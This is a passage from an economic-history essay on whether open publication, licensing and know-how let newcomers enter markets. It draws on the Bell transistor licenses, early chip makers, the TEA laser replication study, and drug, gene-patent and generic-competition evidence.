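The decree had almost no effect in telecommunications. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, which made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment, and they refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that permission to use the patents was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product". Watzinger and colleagues found no sign that telephone technology had run out of new ideas, since Bell's own telephone patents continued to appear and to attract citations. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger,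 Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

Bell's telephone patents were public, and a 1956 decree made them free, but AT&T kept its monopoly until the government broke it up in the early 1980s. This is strong evidence against the claim that publication alone makes a leader vulnerable. The decree did help outsiders in radio, instruments and motor vehicles, where Bell did not control the customers.

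### Who took over the transistor market

Citations track inventions, so they don't show who sold the transistors. Sales shifted heavily toward newcomers, though more slowly than people often suppose.

The vacuum-tube makers started in the strongest position. They already sold components to the electronics industry, they had large laboratories, and General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse had rights to Bell's patents before the 1952 licenses. The transistor made their knowledge of tubes obsolete, but it also improved the other electronic equipment they sold, and they adopted it quickly. In the late 1950s, Time's *Transistor Transition* reported that RCA, General Electric and Sylvania dominated transistors for consumer products, while smaller companies led in many of the higher-quality devices that the military and computer makers needed.

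In 1959, Western Electric and eight vacuum-tube firms had 37 percent of US semiconductor sales, and newer producers had the other 63 percent. Langlois and Steinmueller take these figures from a 1971 book by the economist John Tilton. Their chapter also lists the ten leading American sellers in each of four years. The table below shows the top five for each year and how many of the ten were vacuum-tube firms (General Electric, RCA, Philco, Sylvania, Westinghouse or Raytheon).

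| Year and product | Five leading sellers, in order | Vacuum-tube firms in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1955, transistors | Hughes, Transitron, Philco, Sylvania, Texas Instruments | 5 |
| 1960, semiconductors | Texas Instruments, Transitron, Philco, General Electric, RCA | 4 |
| 1965, semiconductors | Texas Instruments, Motorola, Fairchild, General Instrument, General Electric | 4 |
| 1975, integrated circuits | Texas Instruments, Fairchild, National, Intel, Motorola | 1 |

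An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first practical ones in 1958 and 1959. After a patent dispute, they agreed in 1966 to share the rights and license them to anyone for 2 to 4 percent of profits. Their policy resembled Bell's, and another wave of companies entered the industry. Intel, whose founders had left Fairchild in 1968, had the world's best-selling chip by 1972.

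Some newcomers also lost their places. Transitron was second in 1955 and 1960, ninth in 1965 and missing from the list in 1975. But Texas Instruments was first in 1960 and still first in 1975, so entering the market was easier than displacing the leader. The list leaves out companies that made chips only for themselves, such as IBM, the world's largest chip producer by the 1970s.

Many of the newcomers were existing companies. Hughes was an aircraft company that began making semiconductors for its own weapons systems, and Motorola already made electronics. Small firms also entered. Herman Fialkov founded General Transistor in 1954 with $105,000, despite advice that only giant firms could hold a market. The $25,000 advance would have used almost a quarter of that money, which suggests that a determined small company could afford Bell's terms, but not easily.

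In 1959 the older firms, including Western Electric, accounted for half of the industry's privately funded research but only 37 percent of its sales, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why the vacuum-tube firms fell behind. Langlois and Steinmueller point instead to how the companies were run. Semiconductors were a small part of General Electric's or RCA's business and got little attention from senior managers, but they dominated company strategy at Texas Instruments and Fairchild. Several newcomers also hired researchers away from Bell.

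The newcomers overtook the vacuum-tube makers, not AT&T, which had published the research. AT&T made its profits from telephone service and helped the newcomers. It did not sell transistors on the open market, and after 1956 the decree would have stopped it from doing so. If Western Electric had been free to sell transistors to everyone, newcomers would have faced a much stronger rival, and Bell might not have taught them so willingly.

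### Military buyers and a growing market

Growing demand could explain much of the entry. US semiconductor sales rose from $40 million in 1955 to $542 million in 1960, according to History of Computer Communications. In a simple model where each firm pays a fixed cost to enter, a market 13.5 times as large can support about 3.7 times as many firms (the square root of 13.5), even if open research doesn't lower that cost. In a market of constant size, publication, licenses and training together would have had to cut the entry cost by 93 percent to support the same increase in firms.

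Government was the largest single source of that demand. It bought between 36 and 39 percent of semiconductor output each year from 1955 to 1958, and 48 percent in 1960. Because the armed forces cared more about performance than cost, military transistors sold for about four times the civilian price from 1955 to 1959. According to History of Computer Communications, government bought all chips in 1962 and 37 percent in 1968, largely for missile guidance and the Apollo moon program.

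Military money helped newer firms mainly through purchases. In 1959 the established firms received 78 percent of government research funding for semiconductors, but newer firms made 69 percent of sales to the military, slightly more than their share of the total market. Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that purchases did more for the industry than research grants. The government spent $5 million on silicon transistor research, but Texas Instruments developed the successful transistor with its own money because it expected the military to buy it. The armed forces also insisted on having a second supplier for many chips, which spread the technology further.

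Access to the patents seems to have contributed to the surge in citations that Nagler and colleagues found, apart from any effect of military demand. IBM, RCA and General Electric already had licensing agreements with Bell and were well placed to benefit from a military boom, but their citations to the transistor patents rose much less than those of other firms outside telecommunications. The rise of new sellers is harder to attribute, because they had both licenses to make transistors and the military as a customer.

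European companies also got Bell's licenses, but American procurement rules largely shut them out of US military and space contracts. Ten of Bell's 35 original licensees were European, and 12 European companies sent people to the April 1952 course. But large, diversified electronics companies such as Philips and Siemens remained the leading producers in Europe, and their customers mostly wanted components for radios and other consumer goods. These companies competed well in germanium transistors until at least 1964 but were slow to move to silicon and then to chips. In 1961 West Germany, Britain and France together produced $97 million worth of semiconductors, compared with $607 million in the United States.

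The two continents differed in more than military demand, so comparing them cannot show how much of the American result that demand caused. The comparison does show that Bell's papers, licenses and training were not enough by themselves for new firms to become industry leaders. Japan's industry also consisted mainly of established electronics companies. Its government steered foreign technology toward firms it thought would use it well, and the state telephone monopoly bought from only four main suppliers. Sony was one of the few companies that got around this system.

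## Know-how that papers do not carry

Bell printed its lessons and still brought engineers to the factory, which suggests that the books left something out. Several laboratories tried to copy a laser from the early 1970s that had cheap parts and that its inventors had described in journals. Their attempts help test how much written instructions leave out.

### Copying a laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser makes a powerful infrared beam by passing electricity through carbon dioxide. Raising the gas pressure gives more power, but it also makes the current jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defense laboratory prevented arcing by sending very short pulses of current across the laser rather than along it. The laboratory kept the laser secret until early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built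 the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) traces where they learned how. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had sent people to work there. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, published or unpublished, though several had tried. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the specifications but had never built the laser also failed.

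This was partly because authors held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. The early articles mainly established who had done it first.

The inventors also couldn't write down what they had not noticed. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode. People working from the circuit diagram, which allowed either arrangement, naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire had too much inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) for the laser to work.

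Contact with a source laboratory could also mislead people. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. But a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

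Collins's two accounts differ on how good the articles were. In 2021 he recalled that the journals had very good information, but in 1974 he had reported that some scientists thought the early articles would have been more misleading than helpful. If the articles lacked detail, fuller ones might have been enough. A later article did include scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right. Collins published before the laboratory had finished its attempt.

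A phone call is an easy way to get know-how if the person at the other end wants to help. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. The most open British laboratory was a government one, so far ahead that the universities were no threat to it. AT&T was in a similar position when it taught transistor technology to companies outside the telephone business.

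Collins acknowledged that the case suited his argument unusually well, since the field was new and the knowledge concerned visible equipment. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial on later work of this kind, called the significance of tacit knowledge debatable. The British laboratories wanted lasers for research, so their experience doesn't show whether such know-how decides who wins a market.

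### Four chip makers

The early chip industry gives some evidence on markets. *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences in the Early History* (Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues, 2000) compared four companies that entered it by different routes. All four could draw on Bell's patents and publications. Sprague and Motorola had also sent people to Bell's courses, and William Shockley, whose company was the third, had taken part in them for Bell. Only Fairchild, founded in 1957, had no direct link to the courses.

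In 1954 the capacitor maker Sprague Electric licensed a transistor from Philco that it could make with electrochemical methods similar to those it already used, and in 1956 it hired a whole team from Philco to run a new factory in New Hampshire. The factory was some distance from the research laboratory, and the founder, who knew little semiconductor science, often overruled the head of research. The Philco design became obsolete while it was still profitable. In 1962 Sprague hired another team, from Westinghouse, which got newer silicon devices into production but worsened relations between the factory and the laboratory. The founder's son later moved semiconductor research into another factory, where many employees quit because they didn't want to work under a researcher. Sprague never gained a significant share of the market.

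Motorola made radios and other communications equipment. Its semiconductor laboratory in Phoenix, which had more than 800 people by 1954, concentrated on making other people's discoveries work in products. Management insisted on constant contact between the laboratory and the divisions that used its devices. When growth weakened that contact, Motorola hired the Harvard physicist Les Hogan, who in the late 1950s made each product group responsible for both research and production. Motorola struggled with integrated circuits at first, but by 1967 it had about 12 percent of that market, roughly a third of Fairchild's share. It later became one of the world's largest chip makers.

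Shockley's company began with more scientific knowledge than any of the others. In 1956, 12 of its 37 staff had doctorates and only four were mechanical designers or production workers. Shockley had planned to make a silicon transistor developed at Bell Labs, but dropped it for the four-layer diode, which he had invented. By 1960 the company had no appreciable sales.

Eight of Shockley's researchers left in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor, partly because they wanted to make something they could sell. They had a silicon transistor in production within months. Most of Fairchild's research groups specialized in one step of production. Researchers tried an educated guess first and studied the science only if the guess failed. This approach led to the planar process in 1958, which makes transistors more reliable by leaving a protective layer of oxide on the silicon, and then to Robert Noyce's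 integrated circuit in 1959. Fairchild later opened factories far from its laboratory, lost the close coordination between the two, and began to lose market share.

Holbrook and colleagues judge that coordinating research with production was perhaps the most important influence on these companies' success, but they studied only four firms and chose them partly because good records existed. Money also mattered. Motorola sold enough semiconductors to pay for a broad research program, while Sprague, which started late on the newer silicon methods, never sold enough to cover its research. That part of Sprague's failure looks more like Sutton's quality race than a shortage of know-how.

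The comparison also suggests when a company can hire people to get the know-how it lacks. Until integrated circuits arrived, Sprague, Motorola and Shockley kept up by hiring individuals and whole teams. Integrated circuits required many interrelated techniques, and a company that lacked some of them had trouble using the rest. Sprague and Motorola were also far from northern California, and their older contacts, such as Bell and RCA, were no longer at the technological frontier.

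### Know-how moves with people

Gordon Teal was one of the most important researchers to leave Bell Labs for a newer company. At Bell he had pushed for making transistors from large single crystals, an idea his managers, including Shockley, long rejected. In 1952 he went to Texas Instruments to direct its first research department, according to the National Academies' *Gordon K. Teal*, and assembled a group to work toward silicon transistors.

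IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* recounts a conference in Dayton, Ohio, on May 10, 1954, where a series of engineers lamented the difficulty of making silicon transistors before Gordon Teal of Texas Instruments announced that he had a few in his pocket. BloombergQuint's *Gordon Teal's Germanium Passion Helped Build the Digital World* attributes this head start to Teal's experience of growing crystals. Bell still had the know-how, since the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?* credits Morris Tanenbaum of Bell Labs with making a silicon transistor shortly before Texas Instruments did. But Texas Instruments, unlike Bell, sold transistors on the open market.

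Shockley's departure from Bell in 1955 led to a longer series of moves between companies. He hired some of his staff from Bell, and eight of his employees then left for Fairchild, taking their experience of silicon and of building production equipment. Fairchild's employees later founded many of the companies in today's industry. Noyce and Gordon Moore, two of the eight, left with Andrew Grove to start Intel, where they allowed research only on the factory floor. Fairchild replaced them by hiring Hogan from Motorola. Information also moved between companies in other ways. Fairchild's laboratory reports from 1960 to 1966 mention some 71 firms that supplied or received it.

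California law made such departures easier. Non-compete agreements bar employees from joining or founding a rival for some time after they leave, and California has long refused to enforce most of them. Holbrook and colleagues list tolerance of moves between competitors among the policies that sped up the industry's progress, but their four cases can't isolate the effect of California's rule. Several important moves happened without the rule. Teal went from New Jersey to Texas, Sprague hired its teams in New England, and Motorola recruited for Arizona. The rule may have mattered more for repeated spin-offs in one place than for hiring in general.

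Later patent data support a role for the law. Companies patent more where many inventors work nearby, mostly because of their new hires, and the effect is concentrated in states and industries where non-compete agreements are harder to enforce. But a large company can benefit from such hiring as easily as a new one. Using US Census data, Babina and Howell found that when companies spend more on research, more of their employees leave to join the founding teams of start-ups, but no more leave for other established firms. Most of those start-ups are outside the former employer's industry, so the eight who left Shockley to compete with him were not typical.

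### What the leaders chose to publish

Companies also decide which parts of their know-how to write down. Early microchips offer an unusual test of how a lead affects that decision, because some laboratories got their lead by luck. Before 1957, researchers used silicon and germanium as close substitutes. The planar process then worked on silicon but not on germanium, whose oxide was inferior. This suddenly put laboratories that had been using silicon ahead of those using germanium in the same field of research.

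*The making of high-tech clusters* (Zeng 2024, preliminary draft) compares such laboratories from 1953 to 1965. By 1965 the silicon laboratories had about 41 percent more microchip-related patents. They also published more about fabrication through the electronics engineers' professional association, starting only around the fifth year. From 1962 to 1965 the increase was 0.16 publications per field every two years, compared with an average of 0.39. Publications with experimental details rose by 0.05, compared with an average of 0.51, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

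Zeng interprets this as strategy, because fabrication details make it cheaper for customers to build on the leader's design, while experimental details would mostly help rivals. The increase came from laboratories whose parent companies already sold products in the field, as one would expect if the aim was to win customers. In fields the association did not cover, the silicon laboratories still led in patents but had no lasting advantage in the number of product lines.

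The evidence that leaders held back is weaker than the evidence that they published. They did not cut their experimental publications, and the margins of error for the two estimates overlap. Companies like Sprague found fabrication hard, so these papers probably helped some rivals, and Zeng accepts that rivals could learn from them. The increase came mainly from papers for in-person conferences, where engineers could ask questions that readers could not. There was no clear rise in other publications.

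The later version of the paper, Zeng's *The making of high-tech spillovers* (2025), compares selective sharing to advertising, because presenting a technique makes the leader's products look more distinctive to buyers but also helps competitors. Its abstract still describes leaders as selective but no longer mentions experimental details.

### How long the barrier lasts

Know-how can delay rivals without keeping them out for good. In the longest delay among the cases here, Western laboratories were unable for about two decades to reproduce Moscow scientists' measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Missing know-how explains at least part of the delay, and mistrust between the two sides lengthened it. The table compares this case with the others.

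| What others had to learn | Delay | What the delay measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced version of the TEA laser | Six months at most | How far a British and a French laboratory were behind the Canadians |
| TEA laser electrodes | About six months | Time one laboratory could have saved by cooperating with another |
| Microchips, starting from germanium | About three years | Gap to the first microchip-related patent |
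| Planar transistors at Sprague | At least four years | From Fairchild's invention to the hiring of the Westinghouse team |
| Integrated circuits at Motorola | Eight years | From Noyce's invention to a 12 percent market share |
| Sapphire measurements | About 20 years | Time until Western laboratories matched the Moscow result |

These figures measure different things, and money, strategy or patents caused part of each delay in the chip industry. Zeng's three-year figure also excludes the roughly half of cases in which a laboratory patented nothing related to microchips in the field. Those laboratories may have faced a permanent barrier, or they may have lost interest.

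The barrier weakens in two ways. Know-how gets written into better manuals or built into products that others can buy. By 1974, two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory had bought one after failing to build its own. Know-how also goes out of date. Many of the manufacturing techniques that Bell taught in 1952 were for a type of transistor that Shockley's newer design was already replacing. Trlifaj (2025) found that the effect of published technical information about wireless products also faded over several years, and that the information helped foreign rivals more than domestic ones.

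Old know-how can hold a company back. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that a company's skills are often as hard to abandon as to learn. Sprague stayed with electrochemical transistors while they were profitable, and Fairchild was so committed to one kind of transistor that Noyce, Moore and Grove found it easier to leave than to change course.

How much a delay protects the leader therefore depends on how fast the technology changes. Texas Instruments and Fairchild released new chip designs every year, so a rival three years behind was several designs behind, and customers might have settled on the leader by the time the rival caught up. But a larger change in the technology could make much of the leader's experience irrelevant. Intel's founders built the company around a newer kind of transistor, and it soon became one of the industry's leaders.

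## Drugs: open science, patented products and costly trials

Chip makers could read Bell's papers, hold its license and still fail to make a good transistor. Drugs are usually easier to copy. Most are small molecules, and a competent chemist who knows the formula can generally work out how to make one. Drug companies are therefore less protected by know-how than chip makers were, and depend more on patents. According to the National Academies' *U.S. Industry in 2000*, the drug industry is one of the few in which patent policy matters so much.

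Universities and government laboratories publish most of the basic biology behind new drugs, such as which protein a disease depends on. A company that finds a molecule to act on that protein patents it, and the published patent keeps others from selling the molecule until about twenty years after filing. Before selling the drug, the company must also show regulators through human trials that the drug is safe and works. An outsider can therefore read nearly everything and still lack permission to make the drug or the money to test it. Governments have sometimes removed only one of these obstacles, which gives a rough idea of how much each one matters.

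### Penicillin and tetracycline

Alexander Fleming published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but for more than ten years no company made the drug for sale. Part of the problem was scientific, since the mold produced tiny amounts of an unstable substance that Fleming could not purify. An Oxford team led by Howard Florey purified it and reported in 1940 that it cured infected mice, but nobody could yet make enough to treat many people.

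During the Second World War, the American government had companies and public laboratories share what they learned about growing the penicillin mold in large tanks, and the armed forces wanted all the penicillin they could get. The National Academies recount that the government also spent almost $3 million on research, let companies write off new plants quickly for tax purposes, and sold them its own plants at half cost after the war. Nobody held a patent on penicillin itself, and about twenty companies made it. The price of a dose fell from about $20 in 1943 to about 55 cents in 1946.

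Penicillin's makers had much more than published science, so they resembled Bell's licensees more than inventors at a patent library. Pfizer was a chemical company that sold citric acid in bulk, and its experience making the acid by fermentation helped it become the largest penicillin producer by the end of the war. But with so many sellers, penicillin soon made little profit, and Pfizer and its rivals began testing soil samples for microbes that made new antibiotics they could patent.

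By the mid-1950s drug companies were selling several "broad-spectrum" antibiotics, which work against more kinds of bacteria than penicillin does. According to the court opinion in *American Cyanamid v. FTC*, available from Justia, Cyanamid owned the patents on one, chlortetracycline, and Pfizer owned the patent on another, oxytetracycline. Pfizer also owned the patent on tetracycline, the most popular of these drugs. It licensed Cyanamid and Bristol to make and sell tetracycline, and Squibb and Upjohn only to sell it.

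A market with five sellers is always highly concentrated by today's guideline. For most of the 1950s, all five charged druggists about $30 for 100 tetracycline capsules that cost less than $4 to make. Tetracycline was newer than penicillin and treated more diseases, so some premium was natural. But anyone could read the patent describing it, and other companies could certainly have made it if they had been permitted to.

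After a two-year investigation, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused six companies of rigging the price of tetracycline, Time reported in 1958. The six were the five sellers, with Bristol and its parent company counted separately. According to Time's *Government Dissent on Wonder Drugs*, the FTC also argued that Pfizer should never have received the patent, because the method of making the drug was obvious to anyone skilled in the field. Pfizer's president, John McKeen, denied any conspiracy. The patent examiner later testified that he would have refused the patent if Cyanamid had told him what it knew, according to a 1968 court decision quoted by Syfert.

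The FTC's case took ten years. In 1966 an appeals court threw out the agency's first order because its chairman had earlier investigated the industry as a Senate lawyer. In 1968 the court upheld a second order, which made Pfizer and Cyanamid license tetracycline to any American company for a royalty of 2.5 percent. By then the patent had about four years left. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted Pfizer, Cyanamid and Bristol of conspiracy in 1967, but an appeals court overturned the verdict and the companies won the retrial. So the evidence that the patent was undeserved is stronger than the evidence that the companies agreed on prices. The five sellers could see each other's price lists, so they may have matched prices without an agreement.

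Patented antibiotics did not make the drug industry as a whole more concentrated, though a company could control an individual treatment. Temin (1979), in *Technology, Regulation, and Market Structure in the Modern Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that drug companies became much larger in the 1950s and that more of them combined several stages of the business, but that neither concentration nor the industry's relative profitability rose.

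### Reading a gene and using it

Human genes allow a more careful test of the effects of legal restrictions, because there are thousands of genes and different rules applied to different ones. A gene's sequence is the order of the chemical letters in its DNA. Researchers use sequences to link genes to diseases, and companies use those links to develop diagnostic tests and drugs.

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began sequencing in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories had to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private company formed in 1998, published its own draft of the genome in 2001. Anyone could view Celera's data for free but could not pass it on, and companies had to negotiate a license for any commercial use. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although everyone expected the public project to release the same genes by 2003.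 Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said these customers knew this but did not want to wait.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared Celera's 1,682 genes with 2,851 that the public project released in 2001. By 2009, companies and hospitals were using 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others in diagnostic tests. Scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others.

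Part of this gap arose because the public project had given priority to genes already known to matter in medicine, so Celera's were less promising on average. To isolate the effect of Celera's contracts, Williams also tracked the same genes before and after they became public, and compared Celera genes made public in 2002 with those made public in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it became public. Williams estimates that the contracts reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Through 2009, knowledge about the 2003 genes stayed about a year behind knowledge about the 2002 genes.

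A company that wanted a license had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing gene-based products itself and might have copied the idea. Academics could use the data for noncommercial research, but one told Williams she wasn't sure whether she could share it with her graduate students. Williams notes that some researchers may have moved to other genes, in which case the total loss was smaller. Celera may also have sped up the whole effort, since the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared.

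*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) compared 4,858 genes for which the patent office granted a patent with 10,672 for which applicants sought a patent but did not get one. The office published both kinds of application, so anyone could read about all of these genes, and the two groups differed mainly in whether someone held a patent. Both groups had attracted similar amounts of research before the applications.

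Patents made no important difference to later innovation. The estimates rule out a change of more than 2 percent in either papers or clinical trials. They are less precise for diagnostic tests, where they rule out only a fall of more than 17 percent. Sampat and Williams then compared applications that went, more or less at random, to lenient or strict patent examiners. They again found no effect, though this estimate was less precise. They reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2019.

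Scientists often both publish and patent a discovery. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, studied 169 such papers from the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, whose patents were granted an average of about three years after publication. After the grant, citations to the papers fell by 9 to 17 percent compared with similar papers that had no patent. But Fehder, Murray and Stern (2014), in *Intellectual property rights and the evolution of scientific journals as knowledge platforms*, found that the drop was concentrated in the first few years after a journal's founding, and that patent grants eventually had a positive effect on citations.

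| Study | What changed | Who could read the discovery | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams | Contract limits on Celera's data ended | Anyone who accepted Celera's terms | Papers, gene-disease links, diagnostic tests | 20–30% less research and development under the contracts |
| Sampat and Williams | Patent office granted a patent or didn't | Anyone | Papers, clinical trials, diagnostic tests | No important difference |
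| Murray and Stern | Patent arrived after the paper | Anyone with the journal | Citations to the paper | 9–17% fewer |
| Fehder and colleagues | Same, in two journals | Anyone with the journal | Citations to the paper | Fewer at first, more later |

These results can all be true. Celera controlled the data itself, so nobody could begin work without accepting its terms. A gene patent left the sequence in public databases, and only about 5 percent of academic laboratory scientists in one survey regularly checked for patents. Companies rarely sued over gene patents and often tolerated academic use. Harvard engineered the OncoMouse, a mouse that develops cancer, and its licensee, DuPont, demanded rights to later inventions and wanted to review researchers' publications. Sampat and Williams treat those terms, like Celera's, as a limit on access that went beyond an ordinary patent. They also allow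 for other explanations: gene patents may have been narrower than people feared, or companies may have ignored them.

Most of these measures capture follow-on innovation more than competition, and a patent can keep rivals out of a market without harming research. Myriad Genetics held patents on the BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. For years it was almost the only American seller of full BRCA tests, even though the science had been public since the 1990s. In June 2013 the Supreme Court struck down some of those patent claims, and several competitors announced tests within days. Myriad still had an advantage because it had tested far more patients than anyone else and had stopped sharing its data on what rare variants mean.

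### Biotechnology's new firms

Genetic engineering gave newcomers a better opening than almost any other discovery in the industry's history. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues published a way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. The two universities patented it, and Stanford licensed the patents on standard terms, starting at $10,000 a year plus a small royalty on sales. By the time the patents expired in 1997, 468 companies had taken a license and paid about $255 million. As with the transistor, anyone could read the method and any company could buy the right to use it.

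The know-how was scarcer. *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1998), by Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer, tested its importance by tracing where "star" scientists worked. These were the few hundred people who had reported the most discoveries of gene sequences. Companies began using biotechnology where stars were actively publishing, and at about the same time. The stars helped established companies as well as new ones. Other work by Zucker and Darby found that a nearby star helped a firm mainly when the star worked with the firm's own scientists. Places with stars also tended to have great universities and investors, which makes the stars' own effect hard to isolate.

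Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Two years later its scientists made human insulin in bacteria, and Genentech licensed the product to Eli Lilly, which already sold most of the insulin in the United States. Lilly ran the trials and began selling the drug in 1982. Lilly still dominated the market after the new technology changed how companies made insulin. Roche, a large Swiss drug company, bought a majority of Genentech in 1990 and the rest in 2009.

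According to Lee's *Innovation Consolidation* (2020), biotechnology companies typically lack the size, money and expertise for clinical trials, so they usually license their patents to a large drug company, work with one or sell themselves to one. One exception is Amgen, founded in 1980, which brought its own drugs to market and became one of the largest companies in the industry.

### What a trial costs a newcomer

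Testing was much cheaper before the 1960s. In 1959 a Senate subcommittee under Estes Kefauver began hearings on drug prices, including those of antibiotics. The hearings helped produce a 1962 law that made entry into the market harder by requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. *Assessing the Impact of Field of Use Restrictions in Patent Licensing Agreements* cites figures for the average cost of developing a new drug, which rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1973. Inflation explains only a small part of the rise. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, concluded that regulation was a major reason for the higher costs and risks, and that innovation in prescription drugs had become more concentrated in large multinational companies.

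Estimates of the cost of developing an approved drug range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $2.6 billion. The highest well-known figure comes from Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who used confidential data from ten companies in a 2016 study. A little over half of it is money the companies spent, including on drugs that failed, since only about 12 percent of drugs that enter trials win approval. The rest is the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the years of waiting. Critics object to the private data and to the high rate of return the calculation assumes. In 2025 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated a median of about $700 million for 38 recently approved drugs and an average of about $1.3 billion, which a few very expensive drugs pulled up.

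A single trial costs far less. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial used to win approval cost $19 million. A small company can sometimes raise that much, but it then depends on one drug. If each drug that enters trials has a 12 percent chance of approval, a company with one drug has an 88 percent chance of failure, while a company with ten unrelated drugs has a 72 percent chance of at least one approval. A newcomer with good science may therefore have reason to sell to a company with many drugs, even if it could pay for the trial itself.

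Generic (unbranded) drugs became much more common after the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 spared their makers the cost of repeating trials. Before the act, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a drug after its patent expired generally had to repeat much of the testing. The Congressional Budget Office later found that in 1983 only about 35 percent of the best-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic copy. Anyone could read how to make the others, and the law allowed it, but nobody sold copies. The act let generic makers rely on the original company's trials if they showed that their copy was equivalent. Nearly every successful drug then began to attract generics once its patent expired. Generics accounted for 78 percent of prescriptions by 2012, according to Lee, and now account for about 90 percent. When Merck's patent on the cholesterol drug Zocor expired, three competitors entered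 the same day. Generic entry typically cuts prices by about half at first.

Owners of branded drugs have tried to delay generic competition by patenting minor changes to their drugs. Some have also paid generic makers to settle patent challenges and stay out of the market for a time.

Copiers cannot exactly reproduce biologic drugs, which are large molecules made by living cells, so regulators ask for more evidence. BioPharm International's *14 Years Market Exclusivity Unnecessary, Says FTC* summarizes an FTC forecast that a copy would take eight to ten years and cost $100 million to $200 million, against a few million for an ordinary generic. In the simple model of fixed entry costs, a cost fifty times as high leaves room for about one-seventh as many firms. The FTC expected perhaps three rivals per drug and thought the original maker would keep 70 to 90 percent of the market. The arthritis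 drug Humira drew more rivals than the FTC expected, with at least eight companies launching copies in the United States in 2023, but its maker, AbbVie, still had more than 90 percent of prescriptions at the start of 2024.

### A crowded industry of concentrated markets

The drug industry as a whole looks competitive by the usual measures. In the 2012 US census figures that Lee reports, the four largest drug makers had 31.2 percent of sales, and the HHI was 364, about the same as for an industry of 27 equal-sized firms. Even if those four had merged, the HHI would have risen to no more than about 1,100, well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

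But a patient with diabetes cannot switch to an AIDS drug, so each treatment is its own market. Nobody regularly publishes HHIs for single treatments, and the available ones come mostly from merger cases and studies that use their data.

| Market | Year of data | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All drug manufacturing | 2012 | 364 |
| Sleep aids | 2005–2008 | 1,179 |
| Hydrocortisone treatments | 2005–2008 | 1,466 |
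| Antidepressants (SSRIs and SNRIs) | 2000 | 1,834 |
| Diaper rash treatments | 2005–2008 | 1,936 |
| Lice treatments | 2000 | 2,223 |
| Stomach-acid drugs (H2 inhibitors) | 2005–2008 | 2,626 |
| Diarrhea remedies | 2005–2008 | 4,661 |
| Alzheimer's treatments | 2000 | 9,801 |

Six of the eight treatments are above 1,800. The eight are not a random sample, since regulators look most closely at markets where a merger would remove a competitor, and the figures for 2005 to 2008 leave out unbranded products. The figures can also change quickly. Pfizer had nearly all of the Alzheimer's market in 2000, but its drug Aricept lost patent protection in 2010 and generics took over most of its sales.

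Lee explains such patterns with two sets of forces. Patents, high fixed costs, advantages of size and mergers tend to reduce the number of firms in an industry, while new technology, companies selling off divisions, and antitrust enforcement tend to increase it. Lee applies this to drugs, genetically modified crops and software, and argues that the concentrating forces usually outweigh the others in the later stages of bringing a product to market.

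The evidence on drugs supports much of this, including Lee's earlier finding that patents help small firms enter research and large ones keep control of sales. It also suggests that patents only partly explain market concentration. In 2008 nearly half of 90 categories of generic drugs had an HHI above 5,000, the level of a market split equally between two sellers, even though generics face few patents. Many of those markets were probably too small to repay the fixed costs of more than one or two makers.

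Cost alone does not explain the differences between industries either. Bringing a new genetically modified crop trait to market cost an average of $136 million between 2008 and 2012, about a twentieth of DiMasi's figure for a drug. Yet after Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, the HHI was above 3,000 for corn seed and above 2,700 for soybean seed. Seed companies have only a few major crops to develop, whereas drug companies have hundreds of diseases to treat. Seed companies also license patents to each other while suing newcomers. A complex software product can require rights to thousands of patents, while an ordinary drug requires an average of 3.5. One study that Lee cites found that 10 percent more patents in a software market reduced entry by 3 to 8 percent, although the effect was much weaker for entrants with patents of their own.

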